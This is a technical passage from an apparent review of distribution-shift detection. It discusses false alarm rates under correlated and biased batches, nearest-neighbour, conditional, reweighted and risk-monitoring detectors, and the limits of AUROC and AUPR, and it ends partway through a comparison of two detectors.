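The design effect predicts FPRs of about this size. The chosen covariances imply a correlation of about 0.875 between neighbouring points of a Gibbs sample, and so a design effect of 15. A simple test of means would then have an FPR of 49% with one Gibbs sample and 61% with two. The kernel test, which compares whole distributions, has a slightly higher FPR.

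Their other experiment used artificial sounds whose waveform changed slowly from one period to the next. Two sounds generated independently by the same process should count as the same, but the permutation test found a difference in 97% to 99.5% of comparisons. Using 900 and 600 periods instead of 300 and 200 did not reduce the errors. Shuffling the pooled periods destroys their order, so the shuffled samples are all similar mixtures of both sounds, and the original two samples look unusually different from each other by comparison.

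The wild bootstrap keeps the data and the test statistic the same and changes only how the threshold is calculated, so one can use it to confirm that the neglected dependence caused the errors. It multiplies the terms of the statistic by random numbers that change slowly over time, so that neighbouring terms get similar multipliers and the simulated statistics vary about as much as they would with dependent data. In the experiments of Chwialkowski and colleagues, it reduced the FPR to between 5% and 11% on the Gibbs samples and between 11% and 15% on the sounds. It also had less power in short recordings. When the sounds differed, it detected the difference in 60% of comparisons at the smallest sample size and 99.5% at the largest.

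### Groups with different false positive rates

Detectors that score inputs one at a time can raise too many alarms on a biased batch, even though they do not compare proportions and correlation between two images does not change the score of either. This happens because their errors are rarely spread evenly across groups. If the training data contain few images of some group, those images tend to lie farther from their nearest neighbours and the model tends to be less certain about them, either of which raises the score.

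The overall FPR is an average over the groups, weighted by their shares $\pi_g$ in the unshifted data:

$$\text{FPR} = \sum_g \pi_g\,\text{FPR}_g.$$

Suppose 80% of the images in a validation set come from group A, with an FPR of 1%, and 20% from group B, with an FPR of 20%. The overall FPR is $0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 4.8\%$, so the detector appears to meet a 5% target. But on a batch from group B alone, it raises a false alarm on one image in five.

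The effect is larger if a system uses alarms on single images to decide whether a whole batch has shifted. For example, a rule might report a shift if at least 5 of 32 images raise an alarm. The probability of this is 1.7% in a random batch from the validation population and 80% in a batch from group B, even if every image is independent of the others. The error rate in group B is about four times that of the validation population for single images, and nearly fifty times for batches.

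An uneven FPR also distorts estimates of how often shifts occur. In their 2025 paper, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues estimate the shift frequency from the share of alarms, assuming that the detector's TPR and TNR are constant. With a TPR of 80% and an assumed FPR of 4.8%, applying their formula to the alarms on group B would give a shift frequency of about 20%, although none of the images had shifted. They found only small errors in their estimates of the TNR, but on three of their five datasets the familiar validation and test images all came from a single context, so the mix of groups could change little.

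### Where bias enters

Bias in the training set can also cause false alarms, even when the incoming batch is representative. If the wildlife camera's reference sample is 90% night images and the incoming images are half day and half night, the expected gap is again 0.4, and at least 97% of batches of 32 exceed the threshold.

Training data become biased for practical reasons. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease mainly affecting older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to obtain, so the company used university students as its healthy controls. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by signs of age unrelated to the disease. *Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?* (2017), which deals with problems such as electricity theft, describes a similar difficulty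 with customer records. Only inspected customers have labels, and past inspections concentrated on customers who met certain criteria.

An alarm caused by biased training data is often useful. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), a model trained on data that over-represented people aged 25 or under did much worse on the general population. Most of the drop in performance came from kinds of people who were rare in the training data.

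The data used to set the threshold are another source of bias, mainly for single-input detectors. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for day images and 1 for night images. If a team uses only day images to set the threshold for an FPR of 5%, the threshold is 1.645, and 26% of night images exceed it. The threshold is too low for night images even if the training data contain plenty of them and the model handles them well.

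For batch tests, how the threshold data are grouped matters as much as which images they contain. If a team sets the threshold by repeatedly drawing random batches from validation images of 100 patients, each batch will mix many patients. The threshold will then be too low for incoming batches that each come from a single patient, even if the 100 patients represent the population perfectly.

### How bias can hide a real shift

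Biased sampling can also make a detector miss a shift. If the team in the previous example sets its threshold on night images alone, the threshold rises from 1.645 to 2.645. This nearly eliminates false alarms on day images, but it also lowers the TPR from 80% to 44% for shifted images with a mean score of 2.5 and the same standard deviation.

In a batch test, selection can cancel the change that the test is meant to detect. Suppose a daytime fault in a camera raises the share of night images it records from 50% to 90%. If a technician always uploads equal numbers of day and night images, the batches still match the reference sample, and the detector raises no more alarms than before the fault. Selection can also leave out the affected inputs altogether, as when a lens mists up only at night and the batch comes from the daytime.

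Correlated inputs make shifts harder to detect even after a user has corrected the threshold. With 32 inputs and a correlation of 0.1, an FPR of 5% requires a threshold of $0.70\sigma$ instead of the $0.35\sigma$ used for independent inputs. If the population mean then moves by $0.5\sigma$, the detector raises an alarm on 29% of correlated batches, compared with 81% of independent batches at the $0.35\sigma$ threshold. A detector can therefore raise many alarms on correlated data and still be poor at detecting shifts, which becomes visible once the alarm rate is corrected.

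Clustering can instead make a test too cautious when the same clusters supply both samples, as when ten fixed cameras provide both the reference images and the incoming batch. Lasting differences between the cameras then affect both samples alike, but a test that ignores the clusters treats these differences as noise. In simulations by Aarts and colleagues with ten clusters, five observations per cluster in each condition and a small effect, such a test had about 25 percentage points less power than an analysis that accounted for the clusters. But when the effect itself varied between clusters, ignoring the variation raised the FPR to as much as 20% to 50%. In the camera example, such variation would mean that each camera changed slightly in its own direction while the average stayed the same.

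The paper's wording, about 25% less power, could also mean a relative loss, and it describes conditions in which the loss was especially pronounced.

### Other causes of false alarms

Some false alarms occur by chance, regardless of how a batch was collected. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) measured their rate at the 5% level by comparing resampled versions of the same medical data 100 times for each variable. The tests found a difference in 2% to 8.5% of comparisons. With 100 repetitions, a true rate of 5% would usually produce results between about 1% and 9%, so this range doesn't suggest a fault in the tests.

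Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$ chance of raising at least one, and one test a day for 30 days has a 79% chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for a fixed number of tests. For monitoring without a fixed end, *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) uses a martingale, a running score that does not grow on average as long as nothing has changed. If the score starts at 1 and never becomes negative, the probability that it ever reaches 100 without a shift is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. In 300 simulated runs of an aircraft taxiing without a shift, each method compared raised at most two false alarms. Neither the Bonferroni correction nor the martingale corrects for sampling bias, because both assume that the underlying tests are valid for the data.

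Very large samples cause unwanted alarms for another reason. With a million inputs in both the batch and the reference sample, the threshold of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a gap of 0.002, and hardly any two real datasets differ by less than that. Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, although the two sets should be random samples from one source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. The p-value was $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, far below the corrected threshold of $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$, but the difference did not harm the classifier.

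A team can distinguish most of these causes by comparing the alarm rate on random batches from the training population with the rate on unshifted batches as they normally arrive. The table assumes a nominal level of 5%.

| Cause | Random batches | Batches as they arrive | Effect of larger batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5% | 5% | None |
| Many uncorrected tests | Above 5% | Above 5% | None |
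| Trivial but real difference | 5% | Above 5% | Rate rises towards 100% |
| Unusual proportions | 5% | Above 5% | Rate rises towards 100% |
| Correlated inputs | 5% | Above 5% | Rate rises, but levels off if the correlation fades |
| Groups with different FPRs (single inputs) | 5% | Above or below 5%, depending on the group | None on the rate per input |

A trivial difference and unusual proportions have the same pattern in the table, but the size of the gap usually distinguishes them. A gap of 0.003 that becomes significant only with a million inputs is probably trivial, whereas a gap of 0.4 in a batch of 32 is not. The direction of the gap also helps. If incoming batches are biased in different ways, brightness will be too low in one batch and too high in the next. A lasting difference, including one caused by biased training data, has the same direction in every batch.

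## Detection methods that allow for biased batches

Alarm thresholds set for random samples are too low for batches grouped by patient, camera or hour. Researchers have tried to prevent the resulting false alarms by choosing a more suitable reference sample, comparing data only within the same recorded conditions, reweighting the reference data, or testing whether the model performs worse instead of whether the data differ. Each approach makes the detector ignore certain differences, some of which may matter to the user.

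### Testing against the most similar training data

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues (2024) compare each batch with the most similar training data instead of the whole training set. Such a detector would compare a night batch from the wildlife camera only with the night images in the training data. The researchers added this step to various detectors that run statistical tests on neural network features, and tried it on covariate shifts and on semantic shifts, in which the content of the images changes. Balanced accuracy typically rose by 0.1 to 0.2, and the FPR on biased batches often fell to zero.

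Balanced accuracy falls by half a point for every point that the FPR or FNR rises. A gain of 0.1 to 0.2 would therefore mean that the FPR fell by 20 to 40 percentage points if the detectors missed as many shifts as before, and by more if they missed more.

An earlier study on video from fishing trawlers used a detector of the same kind. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, in *Addressing Generalization Failure in Deep Detection Models for Fishing Trawler Video Analytics*, set aside the footage with fog, darkness or other difficult conditions and trained object detection models on part of the rest. An ordinary two-sample test could not distinguish the familiar images from the unfamiliar ones. Neighbouring video frames are so similar that the familiar validation images covered only a small part of the training distribution, and this kind of bias does not usually harm the model. The new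 detector worked in four steps:

1. A variational autoencoder compressed each image into a short list of numbers.
2. Principal component analysis reduced each list to two numbers.
3. The detector looked up the nearest neighbours of the batch among the training images.
4. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests compared the batch with these neighbours, and the detector raised an alarm if a p-value fell below 5% after a Bonferroni correction.

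For each batch size, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues drew 1,000 random batches from the validation images, from the difficult footage, and from a separate test set supplied by a competition's organisers. The models did somewhat worse on the organisers' test set than on familiar images, and worst on the difficult footage. The table gives the share of batches that raised an alarm.

| Images per batch | Familiar validation images | Organisers' test set | Difficult footage |
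|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0% | 5.2% |
| 500 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 16.4% | 6.2% | 100% |
| 1,500 | 11.0% | 43.9% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 12.1% | 86.7% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 8.1% | 99.9% | 100% |

With 500 images or more, the detector caught nearly every batch of difficult footage, but its FPR was between 8% and 16% instead of 5%. With 100 images, it raised almost no false alarms but missed 95% of the difficult batches. Batches of 500 and 1,000 raised more alarms on familiar images than on the organisers' test set, so an alarm at those sizes was evidence against the milder shift. All the familiar batches came from one validation set, so the FPR could be quite different on other boats or in other weeks.

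### What the search for neighbours does to the error rates

The null hypothesis of the trawler detector, unlike that of an ordinary two-sample test, is that the batch has the same distribution as some region of the training data. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues call this hypothesis stricter, but more batches satisfy it. In the limit, the comparison with neighbours accepts any batch that selection from the training distribution could produce, so the detector can reliably detect only inputs that the training data barely cover. This suits a user who wants alarms only for unfamiliar inputs.

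The FPR also no longer matches the significance level, because the detector chooses which reference images to use after seeing the batch. Suppose it picks the nearest neighbour in brightness for each of 32 wildlife images, from a reference sample of 10,000. The neighbour of a familiar image is almost equally bright. The fraction of images darker than any brightness $z$ can differ between the batch and its neighbours only through pairs with one image on each side of $z$, and there is rarely more than one such pair. The largest gap is therefore usually $1/32$, or 0.03, while the 5% threshold for two samples of 32 is 0.34. As a result, the FPR is practically zero for any mix of day and night images.

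Such a detector is also very insensitive. If a fault makes some images brighter than every reference image, they all have the brightest reference image as their neighbour, and the gap equals their share of the batch. The gap then exceeds 0.34 only if at least 11 of 32 images are overexposed. A threshold just below $3/32$ would detect three overexposed images and still cause hardly any false alarms.

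Maximum mean discrepancy with a permutation test has the same problem. In the original split, each image and its neighbour are in different groups, which makes the two groups nearly identical. Random splits often put both in the same group, which produces larger differences, so the p-value is close to 1.

The search for neighbours can also raise the FPR. Suppose 32 nearly identical frames share the same nearest training image, and the detector counts that image 32 times. The reference sample then contains only one distinct value. If half of the frames are slightly darker than this image and half slightly brighter, the gap is 0.5 and the detector raises an alarm even though the frames are familiar. Using many different neighbours for each frame avoids this, but brings in less similar images.

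A user therefore has to find the threshold by experiment, by forming batches from held-out familiar data in the way that real batches arrive, running the whole procedure on them, including the search for neighbours, and choosing the score that only 5% of them exceed. The held-out data should come from different patients or nights than the training data. Otherwise a frame's nearest neighbour may be the next frame of the same video, which would make the scores unusually low and the threshold too low for new patients.

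Recalibration does not help detect changes in proportion. If a camera fault raises the share of night images from 50% to 90%, the detector picks a reference sample that is also 90% night. It can also miss a worse fault, in which the camera underexposes its day images until they look like night images. Their nearest neighbours will then be night images, so the detector will raise no alarm.

### Comparing like with like

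If each image had a timestamp, the underexposure would be detectable, because midday images in the batch would look different from midday images in the reference sample. Cobb and Van Looveren turn this comparison into a general test, using methods from research on medical treatments. In a study without random assignment, the treated patients may be older than the others, so a difference in outcome could be due to age. Researchers therefore compare patients of the same age. Context-aware drift detection treats membership of the batch as the treatment, the image as the outcome, and the context, such as the time of day, as the age.

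For a context $c$, let $\mu_{\text{ref}}(c)$ be the average position of the reference inputs with that context, after a kernel has mapped them into a new space as in maximum mean discrepancy, and let $\mu_{\text{batch}}(c)$ be the same average for the batch. The test statistic is the squared distance between the two, averaged over the contexts $c_1, \dots, c_n$ of the inputs in the batch:

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\|\mu_{\text{ref}}(c_i) - \mu_{\text{batch}}(c_i)\bigr\|^2.$$

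Few inputs have exactly the same time or temperature, so the test estimates both averages by regression, which also uses inputs with similar contexts. The test gives more weight to differences that occur under conditions common in the batch than to those that occur under rare ones.

An ordinary permutation test would give the wrong p-value for this statistic. Suppose the reference sample has 500 day and 500 night images, and the batch has 10 day and 90 night images. Random reassignment gives every image the same chance of landing in the simulated batch, so simulated batches have 54% night images on average. The real batch, with 90%, looks extreme. Cobb and Van Looveren instead reassign each image with a probability that depends on its context. Of the 590 night images, 90 came from the batch, so each night image has a $90/590 \approx 15\%$ chance of landing in the simulated batch. Each day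 image has a $10/510 \approx 2\%$ chance. The simulated batches then also have 90 night and 10 day images on average, and the real batch stands out only if its images differ from reference images with the same context. With many or continuous contexts, a classifier has to estimate these probabilities, and poor estimates can distort the p-value.

With only two contexts, such as day and night, a user could compare night batches with night images. Cobb and Van Looveren point out that this does not work in general, because usually the proportions of the contexts change. If 70% of a batch comes from rainy weather, spread over several hours and temperatures, no single subset of the reference data has the same mix. The test can also use less obvious contexts, such as the shares of known subpopulations or the model's own predictions.

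Another possible context is the model's uncertainty. A model can be uncertain about familiar but ambiguous inputs, such as a blurred photo of an animal at dusk, or about inputs unlike anything in its training data. When the test compares uncertain inputs with uncertain reference inputs, an increase in the number of blurred photos should not raise an alarm, but photos of a new species should.

Nearest-neighbour selection resembles a conditional test that uses the image's features as the context. Once the detector has matched images on those features, it has little left to compare. A conditional test stays sensitive because its context comes from another source, such as a clock.

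False alarms can still come from harmless conditions that nobody listed or recorded. They can also come from related inputs, because the test assumes that inputs are independent once their contexts are known, and all the images from one night may show the same fox. If images from the same night still have a correlation of 0.1, a test of means that ignores this has an FPR of about 33% on 32 such images, the same as without the timestamps.

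The conditional test is also designed to ignore any shift in the contexts themselves. If a fault raises the share of night images from 50% to 90%, a user can detect it by checking the timestamps separately, which is easy once they are recorded.

### Matching patients to compare devices

Medical researchers often control for context before the test by matching. *Unsupervised Domain Shift Detection with Interpretable Subspace Attribution* (Springer and Laio, 2026) matches patients by age and sex to isolate differences between measurement devices. If one device had mostly recorded older patients, a test on the unmatched data might detect a difference caused by age rather than by the devices.

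The detector searches for regions of the feature space where one dataset is unusually dense compared with the other. If it finds one, it identifies the few features that show the difference most clearly. These features help explain the difference. If they vary with age, they suggest incomplete matching, whereas a difference in background noise suggests that the device is responsible.

Matching the reference sample to the batch reduces the amount of usable data. Suppose a ward has 50 patients over 75 and 50 younger ones, and the reference sample has 100 older and 900 younger patients. A reference sample with the ward's age mix can contain at most 200 patients, because only 100 older ones are available. For a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level, this raises the threshold for the gap between the two distributions from 0.14 to 0.17, which is a small loss of sensitivity compared with the large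 age difference that matching removes.

Matching on age and sex does not use the features that the test will compare, so unlike the search for neighbours, it doesn't force the two samples to agree on those features. But it balances only age and sex. If one device is in a specialist clinic and the other in a general practice, patients of the same age and sex may still have different illnesses, and this could look like a difference between the devices.

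Springer and Laio also give a protocol for extracting subsets from two unlabelled datasets so that no detectable difference remains between them. This could be useful for training a model on data from both devices. However, smaller subsets can differ more without the difference being detected. With a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, two samples of 2,000 show no significant difference if the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is below 0.04, but for two samples of 100 the limit is 0.19. And because the protocol removes whatever differs, it could remove the patients for whom the devices disagree.

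### Reweighting the reference data

A user can also keep the whole reference sample and weight its members differently. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *WATCH* to monitor a model that receives cases one at a time and learns the correct answer afterwards. They want the monitor to adapt to mild changes in the inputs and raise an alarm only for changes that are too severe or that alter the relation between input and label.

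WATCH starts with a score for how badly the model did on each case, such as the difference between the prediction and the correct value. It compares the new case's score $v_{n+1}$ with the scores $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of earlier, labelled cases and calculates a p-value:

$$p = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \tilde{w}_i\,\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{v_i > v_{n+1}\} + u\,\mathbf{1}\{v_i = v_{n+1}\}\bigr].$$

The weights $\tilde{w}_i$ add up to 1, each indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. With equal weights, $p$ is the share of cases on which the model did worse, apart from ties, and it is uniformly distributed if all the cases are exchangeable.

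On the older patients' ward, the hospital's model is wrong for 18% of patients instead of 10%. Suppose its wrong predictions have higher scores than its right ones. If all reference patients have equal weights, every wrong prediction gets a p-value below about 0.10, so 18% of patients on the ward get such a p-value and the monitor accumulates evidence of a shift. If WATCH instead gives older reference patients a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 0.56, before scaling the weights to add up to 1, the weighted share of wrong predictions in the reference sample is also 18%, and the p-values on the ward are uniform again.

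Weighting reduces the effective size of the reference sample. Kish's formula divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares, which gives an effective size of about 360 for 1,000 reference patients with these weights. The effective size falls further as the batch becomes less like the reference data, because a few patients then receive most of the total weight.

WATCH combines p-values over time into the running score of a martingale. One such rule multiplies the score by $1.5 - p$ after each case, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. The multiplier averages 1 when $p$ is uniform. If the p-values are also independent, an alarm threshold of $c$ limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most $1/c$. Other rules raise the score when p-values are high or leave it unchanged, and WATCH divides its score among the rules.

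WATCH starts adapting its weights when a separate martingale, which depends only on the inputs, detects a change. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with the example of predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. They simulated three changes and averaged the results over 20 random runs. WATCH adapted to a mild shift towards young adults without raising an alarm. It raised an alarm when the patients became much older than those in the training data, and when the relation between age and risk changed, as it might if a new microbe affected children severely. In the second of these cases, the input-only martingale had detected nothing, which indicated that the relation between the inputs and the label had changed while the inputs had not.

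A mild change in the mix of patients therefore shows up in the input-only martingale even if WATCH raises no alarm. The nearest-neighbour detector keeps no record of such changes.

The absence of an alarm can still mislead a user. With accurate weights, WATCH would raise no alarm about the ward of older patients, although the model's error rate there is almost twice the hospital's average. WATCH is part of a method that gives each patient a set of plausible answers and can enlarge these sets when the inputs change, so that they still contain the right answer as often as promised. Doctors who see the sets will notice that the model has become less precise, but those who see only a single prediction for each patient get no warning.

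WATCH can still raise false alarms if its weights are wrong. They are likely to be wrong early in a shift, when there are few new cases to estimate them from, or when selection depends on something outside the recorded inputs, such as pain that does not show in an image. Consecutive frames from one patient can also cause false alarms, because their similar scores produce similar p-values, which can make the martingale keep growing. Prinster and colleagues had to correct the theory because earlier versions of the paper omitted a key assumption about the unordered collection of observations, which they call bag sufficiency. They state that the correction does not affect the practical and experimental claims.

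### Alarms only for harm

Other tests replace the null hypothesis of equal distributions with one that allows any harmless difference. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2021) states that ordinary tests raise false alarms over minor differences, even when the training data cover the new inputs well and the model predicts them accurately. The paper's test, D-SOS, uses the null hypothesis that the new sample is not substantively worse than the old one. It gives every input an outlier score and compares how common outliers are in the two samples. Its basic form needs no labels, though a user can define "worse" by predictive performance instead.

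On the wildlife camera, a batch with 90% night images should raise no alarm if night and day images have similar outlier scores, because the new proportions leave the share of outliers unchanged. A batch of unusually ordinary images should raise no alarm either, since having fewer outliers makes it better. But if night images were rare in training and have high scores, a night batch can still raise an alarm even when the model handles it well. The detector can also miss a real drop in performance, because a model can do badly on inputs that are not outliers, such as common images near the boundary between two classes.

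If correct labels arrive soon after each prediction, a monitor can track the model's errors directly. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, let the user choose the highest acceptable average loss $\epsilon$. With $z_t$ for the loss on case $t$, between 0 and 1, the null hypothesis is that

$$\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid \text{past cases}] \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for every } t.$$

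The monitor's score starts at 1 and after $t$ cases equals

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i(z_i - \epsilon)\bigr),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet on case $i$, which may depend only on earlier cases. An alarm follows when the score reaches $1/\delta$, and the probability that this ever happens under the null hypothesis is at most $\delta$. The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, and doesn't compare inputs with the training data at all.

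Suppose the hospital's model has an acceptable error rate of 10%, $\delta$ is 5%, and every bet has size 1. A wrong prediction then multiplies the score by 1.9 and a right one by 0.9. Across the whole hospital, where 10% of predictions are wrong, the multiplier averages 1. On the ward of older patients, where 18% are wrong, the score typically grows by 3% per patient and reaches 20 after about 100 patients, so the risk monitor warns about the ward. A conditional test with age as context, or a weighted test, would accept the same ward.

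Timans and colleagues' monitor can also raise unwanted alarms on correlated inputs. Suppose the model detects polyps reliably in most patients but fails on one odd polyp, and the monitor receives a loss for every frame. Five wrong frames in a row, which take a fifth of a second at 25 frames a second, raise the score from 1 to nearly 25. The guarantee still holds because the null hypothesis is false: after several failures on this polyp, the expected loss on the next frame is above 10%. A clinic that cares about patients in general should instead give the monitor one loss per patient, such as the share of frames that the model got wrong. The test accepts any loss between 0 and 1, so it needs no change.

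The guarantee also applies to only one setting of the model at a time. If a user monitors 20 settings with $\delta = 5\%$, such as 20 thresholds for flagging outliers, up to one on average may be wrongly rejected. The guarantee does not cover choosing the best-looking setting at each moment.

Such a monitor also has to wait for labels. When hospitals learn outcomes only for the patients whom doctors chose to test, the monitor measures the loss on those patients and may miss failures among the rest. In 2021, Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed a related method for tracking a model's risk. Prinster and colleagues say such methods tend to detect shifts more slowly, need more data or require more computation than their own kind of martingale.

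*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, the paper that measured Detectron's many false alarms, uses a second model to estimate the monitored model's errors, so the monitor can work without new labels. This depends on the second model being accurate for the new mix of inputs. If it was trained on few older patients, it may fail on the ward for the same reason as the model it checks.

Estimated losses can also be useful without a test. In *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) argue that a detector should predict how large the loss will be instead of sorting data into shifted and unshifted. They fitted a simple statistical model to artificially altered images and tried it on real shifts. When the task was outlining polyps, its loss predictions were off by 5% on average, equivalent to an average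 error of 0.03 in the overlap between predicted and true outlines. A biased batch that the deep learning system handles well would get a low predicted loss, however unusual its proportions.

The 0.03 is an average, so it doesn't show how large the error is for a particular clinic or a rare type of polyp. A user who wants an alarm must also choose a limit on predicted loss, and prediction errors will sometimes cause false alarms for batches near that limit.

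### The same batches under different tests

The table shows how four of these methods would handle batches from the running examples. It assumes that each detector has a suitable threshold, that the conditional test uses the time of day or the patient's age as its context, and that WATCH has had time to estimate its weights.

| Batch | Nearest training data | Conditional test | WATCH | Risk monitor |
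|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary night | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm if the error rate at night is above the limit |
| Ward of older patients | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Day images that a fault has made as dark as night images | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm if the labels of dark images change | Alarm if errors rise above the limit |
| Consecutive frames from one patient | Usually no alarm if the patient is typical | Alarm possible | Alarm possible | Alarm possible if the model fails on this patient |

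WATCH may detect the darkened images because dark images used to show owls and wolves and now also show daytime animals. The relation between image and label has changed, and reweighting old night images cannot reproduce the new relation. If the same animals appeared by day and by night, and the model recognised them equally well in the dark, neither WATCH nor the risk monitor would raise an alarm, but the conditional test would still detect the broken camera.

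A team with timestamps and some labels could run a conditional test and a risk monitor side by side, since the two detect different problems. An alarm from the conditional test alone would suggest a fault in the equipment that has not yet affected the model's accuracy. An alarm from the risk monitor alone would suggest that the model does badly under familiar conditions, as on the ward. The team would need to apply a Bonferroni correction when running both.

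## What AUROC and AUPR measure and what they leave out

Researchers mostly compare shift detectors by two metrics, AUROC and AUPR. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found no paper on out-of-distribution detection that left out AUROC. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still lists both among the standard metrics for detecting distribution shift. These metrics can help a user choose between detectors, but not set the chosen detector's threshold.

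### Computing the two areas

Suppose a detector scores seven batches, three of which are shifted. The table lists all seven from highest to lowest score, and each row gives the rates for a threshold just below that batch's score.

| Score | Batch | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Shifted | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.8 | Unshifted | 33% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.7 | Shifted | 67% | 25% | 67% |
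| 0.5 | Unshifted | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | Shifted | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.3 | Unshifted | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.2 | Unshifted | 100% | 100% | 43% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold falls, and AUROC is the area beneath it:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}\; d(\text{FPR}).$$

Each unshifted batch moves the curve a quarter of the way to the right, at the height the TPR has reached by then. The area is therefore $(1/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75$. Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 12 ways to pair a shifted batch with an unshifted one, and the shifted batch has the higher score in 9 of them. A detector with random scores has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

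AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is another name for the TPR. A common way to compute it is to average the precision in the rows of the shifted batches, which gives $(1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/3 = 0.76$. A perfect detector again reaches 1, but the chance level is now the share of positive cases (*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, 2026), which is $3/7 = 0.43$ here.

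### Why researchers report them

The right threshold for a detector depends on how a practitioner weighs false positives against false negatives. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, give this reason for reporting AUROC and AUPR instead of accuracy. One clinic may tolerate a false alarm on every fifth batch, while another may switch off a detector that raises one a week. A researcher who publishes a detector usually doesn't know who will use it, so ranking detectors at a single threshold would mislead some readers.

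In *Measuring classifier performance*, the statistician David Hand (2009), a leading critic of AUROC, grants that it is a single number, requires no choices from the user, and gives different researchers the same result from the same data. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare a detector that produces p-values with one that produces distances.

AUROC can also let a team rule out a poor detector without discussing thresholds. At any threshold, every shifted case above it outscores every unshifted case below it. These pairs make up a share $\text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$ of all shifted-unshifted pairs, so AUROC cannot be lower than this product. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.6, no threshold can give it a TPR and a TNR of 80% each, because that would require an AUROC of at least $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$.

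McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, distinguish between comparing models in general, when nobody knows how much harm errors will do, and evaluating a model for a particular deployment, when a team can estimate it. The case for using AUROC and AUPR is strong for general comparisons but doesn't carry over to evaluations for a particular deployment.

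### From an area to an operating point

A detector in use has one threshold at a time, or one for each alarm level if it has two, such as a warning and a shutdown. Each threshold has its own error rates, and users experience only the errors at those thresholds.

AUROC, by contrast, averages over all thresholds, including some that nobody would choose. Four fifths of an ROC curve's horizontal axis lies above an FPR of 20%. The interpretation of AUROC in terms of pairs doesn't describe what a detector does either. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, call it "hardly relevant" to most classification problems, because cases do not usually arrive in pairs with one known to come from each class.

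A high area therefore shows at most that good thresholds exist. An AUROC of 0.95, for example, guarantees that some threshold has a balanced accuracy of at least 0.84, but it doesn't show where that threshold lies. Two detectors with the same AUROC can need very different thresholds. If every score is multiplied by ten, the best threshold also becomes ten times as large, but the AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores doesn't change.

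A high AUROC also does not guarantee good performance at the FPR that a user wants. Every unshifted case above the threshold outscores every shifted case below it, so AUROC cannot exceed $1 - \text{FPR} \times \text{FNR}$. This limit is very loose at low FPRs. At an FPR of 5%, a detector could miss every shifted case and still have an AUROC of 0.95, although real curves are rarely so extreme.

*RankShift* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a detector that caught a smaller share of anomalies on the dataset where its AUROC was higher. The detector compares the mix of event types in each time window of a system log with a reference sample. On logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer, it had an AUROC of 0.983 but caught only 21% of the anomalous windows with a threshold meant to give an FPR of 5%. On logs from another supercomputer, BGL, its AUROC was only 0.699, yet it caught 76% of the anomalous windows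 at the same nominal FPR.

Ahmed's explanation for the contrast on Thunderbird, that one figure averages over all thresholds and the other comes from a single threshold, cannot be complete. The measured FPR on Thunderbird was 4.6%, and an ROC curve through that point has an area of at most $1 - 0.046 \times 0.787 = 0.964$. On BGL the measured FPR was 3.8%, so the area must be at least $0.76 \times 0.962 = 0.73$. Ahmed computed the areas with reference data from the first half of each log and the detection rates with reference data from the second half. The two sets of figures therefore come from differently prepared detectors, and an area measured on one setup may not apply even to the same method on another.

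### Two detectors with crossing curves

The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of the detector with the larger area. Suppose the ROC curve of detector A consists of straight lines through the points (0, 0), (0.05, 0.30), (0.20, 1) and (1, 1), with the FPR first and the TPR second. The curve of detector B runs through (0, 0), (0.01, 0.80) and (1, 1). Adding up the triangles and trapezoids beneath the lines gives

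$$\text{AUROC}_A = 0.0075 + 0.0975 + 0.8 = 0.905, \qquad \text{AUROC}_B = 0.004 + 0.891 = 0.895.$$

| | Detector A | Detector B |
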